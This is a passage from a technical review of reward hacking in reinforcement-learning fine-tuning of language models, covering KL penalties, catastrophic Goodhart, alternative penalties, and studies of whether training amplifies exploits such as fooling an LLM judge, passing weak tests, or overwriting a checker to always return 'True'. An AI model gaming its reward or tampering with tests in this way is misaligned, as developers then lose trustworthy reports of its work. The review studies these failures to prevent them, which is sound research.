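In all these experiments, policies moved a measurable distance from the base model before their true reward fell. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, under certain conditions, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward while its KL divergence shrinks to zero.

Suppose the proxy reward U is the true utility V plus an error X. Whether a KL penalty protects V depends on how often the base model writes texts with extreme errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s > 0. The proof has three steps.

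1. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of texts with errors above t to c/t, where c is any constant. Keep the relative probabilities of the texts on each side of the threshold.
2. The mean error rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the output now has an error above t.
3. The KL divergence is about (c/t) ln( (c/t) / P(X > t) ). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

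For example, let P(X > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1. The base model then writes a text with an error above 10,000 one time in 100 million. A policy that does so one time in 1,000 raises the mean error by about 20, because the average error above a threshold t is 2t. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.01 nats.

| Threshold t | Share of output above t | Rise in mean error | KL divergence (nats) |
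|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |

If the error had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising its mean by 20 would require 200 nats.

The policy in the middle row writes the same texts as the base model 99.9% of the time, so its true utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for cases like this, where a policy can have an enormous proxy reward but be no more useful than the base model. A larger β does not help, because the reward can grow without limit while the penalty goes to zero.

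The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow during training, which leaves room for true utility to grow too. They also think the failure becomes likely if developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A policy that already has a high reward can then raise it by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it loses little reward if its ordinary responses get worse.

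### Errors with light tails

A KL penalty works much better when the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true utility V. The posterior formula weights each text by exp((X + V)/β), which is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β). If X and V are independent among the base model's texts, they therefore remain independent under the posterior policy, and the true utility has exactly the distribution it would have if training had rewarded V alone with the same β. Some of the KL divergence comes from selecting for error, but expected utility still rises as β falls, without limit if V has no upper limit.

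This holds only if the tails are thin enough for the average of exp(X/β) to be finite, as it is for a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* does not list independence as an assumption in the formal statement of its theorem, but its discussion of limits says the proof needs it.

Real errors probably do depend on quality, and then light tails are not enough to protect the true objective. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true utility V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy reward equals V except when V is between −1 and 1, where it includes a normally distributed error with mean zero and a wider spread than V. If we keep only texts with very high proxy rewards, most of them have V between −1 and 1 and large positive errors. As the cutoff rises, the average utility of the texts we keep goes to zero, the same as the base model's.

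The researchers then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards looked roughly normal, while Starling's had one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat, a more realistic base model, Starling's rewards also looked roughly normal. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, since samples of this size contain few extreme cases.

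An automated search for extreme cases changed tokens to raise the reward. The best text it found had a reward of 2.2377, compared with 0.3329 for Llama's ordinary output, but its log-probability under Llama was only −1,339.7. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats. By these figures, its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019 points. The paper reports a gain of 0.02571, which comes from adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them, so the ordinary reward may have been −0.3329. Either gain is tiny. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead write only texts from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs.

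If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails do not explain why the gold scores fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between error and utility, meaning that texts with large errors also tend to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

### Why pass-or-fail rewards are different

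Catastrophic Goodhart requires rewards that can be extremely large, so it does not apply directly to reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail verifier, such as a test suite that gives 0 or 1. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average reward can rise by at most √(KL/2). A policy with a divergence of 0.0105 nats can therefore gain at most about 0.07 points, and the limit goes to zero along with the divergence.

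A KL penalty can still allow more ordinary exploits. An agent can earn a full point by always using an exploit that the base model uses one time in 1,000, at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. The most reward an agent can gain at a given KL divergence also rises with the length of the task. An agent that collects 100 such rewards in one episode could gain up to 7 points with the same 0.0105 nats.

Limiting the reward for each response can create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its reward to a fixed range, it has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one. Squashing the average reward instead of each response's reward doesn't work either, because a heavy-tailed proxy lets a policy get close to the maximum with almost no KL divergence. The best policies under that objective therefore stay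 near the base model and are hardly more useful.

### Penalizing unfamiliar states

KL penalties usually compare the probabilities two policies give to their next action. But an agent can take familiar-looking actions in an unfamiliar situation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a penalty should also depend on which situations the policy reaches.

They define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy had. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. But a policy that optimizes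 speed can make commutes longer by driving in ways that people don't. Under this definition, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches.

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of its time that it spends taking each action in each state:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

Here γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and 1(…) is 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected reward, normalized the same way, is the sum over all state-action pairs of μ(s, a) times the pair's reward.

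Suppose an agent acts for 10,000 steps, and at the first step the base policy opens a door one time in 1,000. The trained agent always opens the door and then acts as the base policy would in the new room. Its action probabilities differ from the base policy's at only one step, by 6.9 nats, which averages 0.0007 nats per step. But it spends almost all its time in a room that the base policy rarely enters, so the divergence between the two occupancy measures is also close to 6.9 nats, however long the episode lasts. A longer episode therefore dilutes a penalty averaged over actions but not a penalty on occupancy measures.

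For a language model writing a single response, the total KL divergence over the response already reflects which states it reaches. Measuring divergence over states separately matters more for agents that change files, websites or other programs.

### Replacing KL with χ²

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. KL averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each outcome, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. Raising a behaviour's probability from p to q gives a χ² divergence of at least

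(q − p)² / ( p (1 − p) )

All three policies in the heavy-tail table have a χ² divergence of about 100, while their KL divergences range from 0.60 down to 0.00015. If the error has a finite standard deviation σ, a policy with a χ² divergence of D can raise the mean error by at most σ√D. So a small χ² divergence rules out a large gain from rare, extreme errors. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to a KL penalty on occupancy measures.

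The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. With a χ² penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each text's base probability by

1 + ( r(y) − r̄ ) / (2λ)

where r(y) is the proxy reward and r̄ is its average under the base model, provided that this is never negative. Its weights rise in a straight line with the reward, while those under a KL penalty rise exponentially. The gain in true reward is then the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the base model, divided by 2λ. Any positive correlation on the base model's own texts is enough to guarantee an improvement. Under a KL penalty, that correlation guarantees an improvement only for small departures from the base model.

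In the programming example where the exploit earns 2, a χ² penalty with λ = 0.1 gives 99.9% honest success, 0.1% exploits and no failures. A KL penalty gives at most 92% honest success at any strength. The χ² penalty also fails when λ is too small, but exploits don't reach half of the output until λ falls to about 0.0001.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that subtracting a χ² penalty on occupancy measures from the proxy reward gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. They couldn't compute this penalty directly during training, so they used a second network to estimate the divergence between the states and actions of the trained and reference policies. In every realistic environment they tested, including traffic control, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true rewards than penalties on actions.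 In some environments, they had trouble finding any action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed useful improvement. As they varied the penalty's strength, χ² gave more stable results than KL, and often a higher true reward.

Like a quantilizer, the χ² penalty discourages rare good solutions as strongly as rare exploits. Making a one-in-a-million solution certain requires 13.8 nats of KL divergence but a χ² divergence of about a million.

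### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Another approach lets the policy move away from the base model but tries to keep it where the reward is reliable. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot. For example, an incorrect answer might fool a judge only if it is formatted in a particular way.

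The *gradient* of the expected reward gives the direction and rate of its steepest increase as the model's parameters change. Their method, *gradient regularization*, subtracts a penalty proportional to the gradient's squared length, which pushes training toward regions where the expected reward is flat. It estimates the effect of the penalty by calculating the gradient a second time at slightly altered parameters. This raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

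They compared the method with a KL penalty on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, they measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they measured accuracy, and the reward came either from a rule that checks the final answer or from a language model judge.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
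|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is the strongest evidence here for a KL penalty. The model trained without one learned to fool the judge and got almost every problem wrong, while the model trained with one ended 18 percentage points above its starting accuracy. When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and held back the smaller one. The smaller model's GSM8K results are averages of three runs, but the table gives no such average for the larger one.

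These results differ from the 2022 finding that a KL penalty merely acts like early stopping. On AlpacaFarm, the KL penalty gave better results even when Ackermann and colleagues stopped the unpenalized runs early. The difference may come from the training algorithm, since their version of GRPO has no built-in limit on each update, so a KL penalty had more to contribute than it did with PPO. Ackermann and colleagues also searched for the best strength for each penalty, while Liu and colleagues tried four fixed strengths and used a different kind of judge. A KL penalty seems able to prevent some reward hacking, but its effect depends heavily on the reward and the training setup.

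Ackermann and colleagues also tested *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy. At the optimum, i rounds of this are equivalent to a single round with a penalty of β/i toward the original model, so resets should only weaken the penalty. In practice, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and reducing β alone did not match that. The researchers attribute the gain to long training between resets, which tends to lead to flatter regions. One of the four models they tested did not benefit.

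The theory behind gradient regularization assumes that actions are points in a continuous space, that the policy draws them from a normal distribution, and that the true reward changes gradually between nearby actions. Text has no obvious measure of distance, and in mathematics a single changed digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge these limits and point out that a proxy could also be wrong over a broad, flat region. They did not see this in their experiments, where the exploits depended on details such as extra brackets and invented HTML tags. But an agent that overwrites its test script earns full reward whatever the rest of its program contains, so that exploit would probably be a flat maximum, which gradient regularization does not discourage.

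## What keeps a model near its starting point when there is no KL penalty?

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, so nothing in their training objective pulls the policy back toward the base model. Ordinary training still limits how far the policy moves, because the policy starts out as the base model, learns only from text it writes itself, and changes only a little with each update. These restraints preserve a model's general abilities fairly well, but the model can still learn to exploit its reward.

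### Which developers dropped the penalty

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe how several published recipes treat the penalty.

| Recipe | What training pulls the policy toward |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Tülu 3 | A fixed reference model |
| DeepSeek's recipes, NVIDIA's ProRL | A reference model that developers periodically replace with a recent version of the policy |
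| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | The most recent policy, through the form of the objective |
| DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Olmo | Nothing |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and Olmo is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Kimi's objective has no explicit KL term. It minimizes the average, over texts y from the most recent policy π_t, of

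( β ln( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − ( r(y) − r̄ ) )²

where r̄ is the average reward of π_t. A text that earns more than average becomes more likely by an amount that depends on β, and going beyond that amount raises the loss. The formula therefore keeps each new policy near the previous one, but nothing ties either of them to the base model.

Developers of closed models mostly don't publish whether they use a KL penalty.

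*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) reports that other teams dropped the penalty because models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn to reason step by step. The NVIDIA team thinks this applies mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and kept a small penalty for a model that could already reason. Penalizing divergence from a fixed reference model can also slow learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard RLVR stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence comes to dominate the objective. The penalty also takes computation, since the reference model has to score every text the policy writes.

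### Training with a stronger or weaker penalty

Three small experiments that varied β give mixed results. *AGPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a variant of GRPO. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) used GRPO to train a model that interprets satellite images. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to explore a scene until it reached a target viewpoint.

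| Experiment | Score with the stronger penalty | Score with the weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *AGPO*, AIME 2024 mathematics problems | 28.5 (β = 0.001) | 30.1 (β = 0) |
| Satellite images, classification | 53.9 (β = 0.04) | 56.3 (β = 0.001) |
| *Where to Look*, overall success | 15.0 (β = 0.05) | 9.4 (β = 0.01) |

The mathematics model did slightly better without the penalty on all five of its benchmarks, but its performance declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps. The satellite model did better with the weaker penalty on three of four tests. With the stronger penalty, it wrote long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before recovering. The exploring model had a success rate of 24.8% before reinforcement learning. GRPO lowered that rate at both settings, but by less with the stronger penalty.

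Liu, Diao and colleagues found that when they trained with standard GRPO and no penalty, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety, fell sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced this collapse. So did a change to GRPO's clipping that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, which involves no comparison with the base model. The final recipe used both, along with several other changes, and improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding. Because the recipe combined so many changes, these gains do not measure what the penalty contributed.

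A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 can steady training, but it does little to keep the model's behaviour near its starting point, because one point of reward offsets 10,000 nats of KL divergence.

### Limits on each step and anchors to the base model

Researchers use "KL control" for two things. A *step limit* restricts how far one round of updates can move the policy from the version that generated the current batch of text. An *anchor* restricts the policy's distance from a fixed reference model. The GRPO objective, as *BFS-PO* (2026) presents it, contains both. Clipping limits the change from the previous version of the policy, and the KL penalty discourages distance from the frozen reference. DAPO removes the penalty and keeps the clipping.

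Clipping works as follows. Let A be a response's *advantage*, meaning how far its reward is above or below the average for its group, and let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Training maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A )

where clip(…) keeps ρ between the two limits. The NVIDIA team set ε₁ to 0.2 and ε₂ to 0.4. Once a good response has become 1.4 times as likely, raising its probability further gains nothing in that round. The next round samples from the new policy and measures ρ from there, so the limit moves along with the model.

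Suppose the base model exploits a test suite one time in a thousand, and each round makes the exploit 1.4 times as likely. After 20 rounds, the model exploits the tests 84% of the time, although no round exceeded the limit.

Many small steps can also take the policy far from the base model. If the rewards of the base model's texts follow a normal distribution and every round reweights the policy in the same way, the KL divergence from the base model grows with the square of the number of rounds. Steps of 0.01 nats put the policy 1 nat from the base model after 10 rounds and 25 nats after 50, which is more than the 10 to 20 nats the silent teacher needed.

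In Huang and colleagues' theory, clipping limits the noise from responses whose probabilities have changed a lot since the model sampled them. The penalty determines the target policy for each round, and clipping alone does not provide the same control over that target.

### What resetting the reference does

When the reference model is reset to the current model, the KL penalty discourages large changes between resets rather than overall distance from the starting point. Liu, Diao and colleagues reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and reinitialized the optimizer (the part of the training program that tracks recent updates) at the same time. When they extended their first run without a reset, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve.

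Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why resets help. They measure a model's *response coverage* by the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best-scoring response. They construct a case in which the base model needs at most six attempts. Ordinary policy-gradient training then makes the best response extremely rare before it recovers, even though the average reward keeps rising. This *coverage collapse* can happen because each update strengthens a response in proportion to how often the model gives it, so a common, fairly good response can crowd out a rarer, better one.

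A penalty toward the base model doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy come within 0.01 of the maximum reward pulls back strongly only after the best response has almost disappeared. Resets let developers keep a strong penalty in every round, because each round needs only a small improvement. With rewards of at most 1, β = 1 and a base model that needs six attempts, the theory guarantees a reward within 0.01 of the maximum after about 250 rounds. On most prompts, the policy also stays at least half as likely as the base model to give a best-scoring response.

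The guarantee holds only if each round comes close to its own optimum, but practical recipes often take only one to four gradient steps per round. The full convergence proofs also cover only simplified models with fixed features, not whole neural networks.

"Best-scoring" here means best according to the proxy reward, so resets also make it easier to reach an exploit that scores highest. In the earlier programming task, honest success starts out 2,000 times as likely as the exploit, but the exploit earns 2 points instead of 1. If each round uses β = 1 and reaches its optimum, the exploit makes up 0.055% of the output after one round, overtakes honest success in the eighth, and reaches 92% after the tenth. If both earned the same reward, honest success would stay 2,000 times as likely after any number of resets.

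Even with unlimited resets, this ideal process approaches a fixed limit, which is the base model restricted to its best-scoring responses. In the example, that limit is 9.2 nats from the base model.

Resets also do more than weaken the penalty. When Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference in RLHF and lowered β each round, the results were better than with a constant β but worse than with resets. They attribute the advantage of resets to the penalty holding the policy near the good region that the previous round found.

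### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning stays near the base model even without an explicit KL penalty. It claims that, of all the policies that solve a new task, training on the model's own samples favours the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

One study trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. For comparison, it trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and varied the settings of both methods to produce dozens of models. It also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar accuracy on the new task but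 lost much of its earlier ability, most of all after mathematics training.

Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller task to find out what predicts this forgetting. They trained a three-layer network to classify images of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could reach perfect accuracy. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each possible predictor, they fitted a curve to forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve explains.

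| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence with the base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Change in weights (L1) | 0.34 |

In the language models, forgetting correlated with KL(base ‖ trained), with an R² of 0.71. A KL penalty uses KL(trained ‖ base) instead, which only lightly penalizes a model for no longer writing something the base model would write, even though that is close to what forgetting means.

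The low score for weight changes casts doubt on the idea that small updates keep a model close to its starting point. Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. What the model writes matters more than how far its weights have moved.

The researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task to separate the effect of using the model's own samples from that of learning from failures. GRPO trained on the model's own correct and wrong answers, while a simpler method trained only on its correct ones. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from another model, and a fourth method added wrong answers from another model. The two methods that used the model's own samples reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence, whether or not they learned from failures.

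But reinforcement learning did not reach the smallest possible divergence. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the fully accurate policy closest to the base model. A network trained on labels drawn from that policy forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why the nearest solution is only an approximation

The theory in *RL's Razor* treats training with a pass-or-fail reward as a cycle of two steps:

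1. Sample texts from the current policy and keep only the successes. The kept texts follow the current policy conditioned on success, which is the closest distribution to the current policy that always succeeds.
2. Fit the policy to the kept texts, then repeat.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this cycle converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among those that always succeed. The proof assumes that the possible policies form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient class of distributions), that some of them always succeed, and that each fit is nearly exact. If the policies can take any form, the result is the base model with its failures removed. The cycle therefore reaches the target that the filter property describes without using a penalty.

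They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. The assumption of a nearly exact fit also matters, because a real update takes only a small step toward the kept texts. Suppose a model can give three answers. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, and the third is wrong. The nearest fully successful policy keeps the correct answers at odds of 3 to 1. But if the model has one adjustable score per answer and we train it with many tiny policy-gradient steps, the odds rise to about 12 to 1 by the time it is right 90% of the time, and to about 38 to 1 at 99%. This happens because the more common correct answer is sampled more often, so each update raises its score more.

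This may help explain why unpenalized GRPO lost variety in the Lean experiment. Losing variety adds little divergence, since a model that gave only the more common answer would be 1.9 nats from the base model, compared with 1.6 for the nearest successful policy.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that training on a model's own samples reduces forgetting, but find that KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU benchmark) and Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests.

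Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 percentage points on the other tasks after supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers to MMLU questions. After GRPO, it lost nothing on average and improved more on MMLU itself. In a test of open-ended conversation, it beat GPT-4's answers 41.6% of the time before training, 0% after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, and 42.0% after GRPO.

Across the smaller models, forgetting had a correlation of 0.52 with KL divergence, with the base model as the first argument. A linear fit would therefore explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting, whereas the R² values in *RL's Razor* come from fitted curves. Some individual results did not follow the trend.

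| Model and training task | Method | KL divergence (nats) | Drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, MMLU | Fine-tuning on its own earlier correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | Fine-tuning on another model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | Fine-tuning on its own earlier correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The last model moved more than 20 times as far as the one above it, and its other scores rose slightly. Answer length probably explains part of the difference, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. For each combination of task and model, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop.

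Chen and colleagues also tested GRPO with β = 0.05 and with no penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty for every model and task, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty was therefore not the main reason GRPO forgot so little. In another experiment, they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data. This caused little or no forgetting, whereas fine-tuning on answers generated only once, before training, caused a lot.

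In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, this protection weakened as a new task moved further from anything the model already did. The simulation represented the model's existing knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. At short distances, training with the reinforcement-learning objective shifted the curve for the new task and left existing knowledge almost intact, but at larger distances the model began to lose existing knowledge.

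### Near the base model but not necessarily honest

The two forgetting studies tested whether a model could still answer general-knowledge questions or write code, but they did not measure reward hacking. A model can keep both abilities while it learns to special-case a test suite.

The theorem in *RL's Razor* also selects the policy nearest the base model only from those that earn the maximum reward. If honest solutions and exploits both earn it, the nearest policy keeps them in the base model's proportions, as the filter property describes. If the exploit earns more than honest work, the nearest maximum-reward policy uses only the exploit.

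When an honest solution and an exploit earn equal reward, updates tend to strengthen whichever the model already produces more often. This favours honest solutions on tasks the base model can already do and exploits on tasks it almost never solves.

GRPO's scoring adds to the problem on hard tasks. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of 16 responses pass, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9. When every legitimate attempt at a problem fails and a single exploit passes, GRPO therefore reinforces the exploit much more strongly than an ordinary success on a problem of medium difficulty.

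Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with a KL penalty and program-checked rewards, which they describe as free of the weaknesses of learned reward models. In the third stage of training, the model still began to repeat its answers and fail to stop. They fixed this by penalizing responses that did not end properly.

Learning only from its own samples also restrains a model less as training gets longer. If each round samples 4,096 responses, an exploit that the model uses in one response per million should appear about once in 244 rounds, so a short run may never reward it. A run of 10,000 rounds should produce it about 41 times, even if training has not made it more common.

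## Does reinforcement learning invent reward exploits or amplify those the base model already has?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning mostly acts on exploits that a model could already produce, but the results differ on how much it increases them. Some show *inheritance*, where exploits keep about the same share of successful answers as in the base model. The filter property predicts this when exploits earn the same reward as honest work. Others show *amplification*, where an exploit that starts out rare takes over much of the model's output. The outcome may depend on whether the exploit works on a single task or on nearly all of them, but the direct evidence for this comes from a very small model.

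### How rare can an exploit be and still spread?

On-policy training strengthens only what the policy writes. If a model uses an exploit with probability p per attempt, the chance that n attempts contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on programming problems, by default with 256 attempts per step. Runs with their larger model, which has 4 billion parameters, lasted about 190 steps on average, so a typical run made roughly 50,000 attempts. If nothing else changed the exploit's frequency, its rarity would have these effects:

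| Starting probability | Expected appearances in 50,000 attempts | Chance that it never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

When an exploit does spread, it spreads slowly at first and then suddenly. Suppose it earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the policy has one adjustable score that sets the exploit's probability q. Policy-gradient training raises q at a rate proportional to q²(1 − q)², because a rare exploit gets few chances to earn reward and each update is a small fraction of an already small probability. While q is small,

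q(t) ≈ q₀ / (1 − q₀t)

where q₀ is the starting probability and t is the number of updates times the learning rate. The exploit takes over when t reaches about 1/q₀. An exploit that starts at one in 1,000 has only doubled halfway through this period, and is still at one in 100 when 90% of it has passed. An exploit ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

GRPO speeds this up by giving a lone success a large advantage, which rises from 3.9 in a group of 16 attempts to 7.9 in a group of 64. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem led to earlier hacking, which they attribute to a better chance of discovering the exploit. The larger advantage may also contribute.

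A model uses the same network for every task, so strengthening an exploit on one task can make it more likely on another where the model has never tried it. We can therefore rule out training strengthening an exploit only if neither the exploit nor anything closely related to it appears anywhere in the run. An exploit that does appear may still keep the same share of the output or become rarer.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

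The best evidence that reward exploits are inherited from the base model comes from Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, publicly fixing the analysis and success criteria before collecting results. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

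Zhang trained three small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, in two ways. One version of each model earned reward for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra ones. Everything else was the same. Both versions trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps of GRPO, without a KL penalty. Each version had five runs with different random seeds.

Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each base model and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These *false positives* earn full reward from the original tests. Random grading errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a test suite with a gap will reward the same wrong program every time.

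The base model's false-positive rate on a task predicted the task's share of rewarded false positives during training. The rank correlation was 0.80 for the Qwen model, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. On tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

Training did not substantially increase the overall share of rewarded programs that were false positives. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

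Many false positives were not errors by the model. Zhang examined all 2,821 from the Qwen runs and judged that 47.6% were wrong programs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. In other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs the task did not allow, expected a different convention or ran out of time. The share of wrong programs was 45.4% for DeepSeek and 62.8% for Llama.

To test whether training had created these errors, Zhang sampled new programs from the base models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the base model's programs gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained model's. The programs also showed no signs of deliberate exploitation. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model was not repeating a single trick.

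Zhang did not preregister the comparison with the base model, so it is weaker evidence than the prediction of where reward would leak. The experiment also used small models and short tasks. A preregistered extension to 800 steps, with three runs per version, found no growth in DeepSeek or Llama. For DeepSeek, the extension had an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. For Llama, it had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points over the full run.

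The filter property describes the optimum of KL-penalized training, so inheritance without the penalty needs another explanation. Zhang points out that a correct program and a false positive in the same GRPO group earn the same reward, so the update doesn't distinguish between them. The update can still favour errors on particular tasks. On tasks where every passing program from the base model was a false positive, only 14.9% of the groups with both passes and failures contained a correct program. Across all tasks, in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. Updates from those groups reinforced wrong programs, but correct programs were also becoming more common elsewhere, and the overall share of false positives among passing programs stayed flat.

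The weak tests also did little measurable harm. Qwen models trained on them collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than models trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points worse on new problems graded with the extra tests. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. About half of the extra false positives rewarded under the weak tests were real bugs, but a gap this small would be easy to overlook in a real training run.

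### Tampering that starts with one example in a hundred

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Countdown-Code*, where the exploit is tampering with the tests. In their task, a model must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It returns two files, one with the numbers, the target and its answer, and one with the function that checks the answer. It can therefore solve the puzzle, replace the checking function with one that always returns "True", or change the target to a number it can reach.

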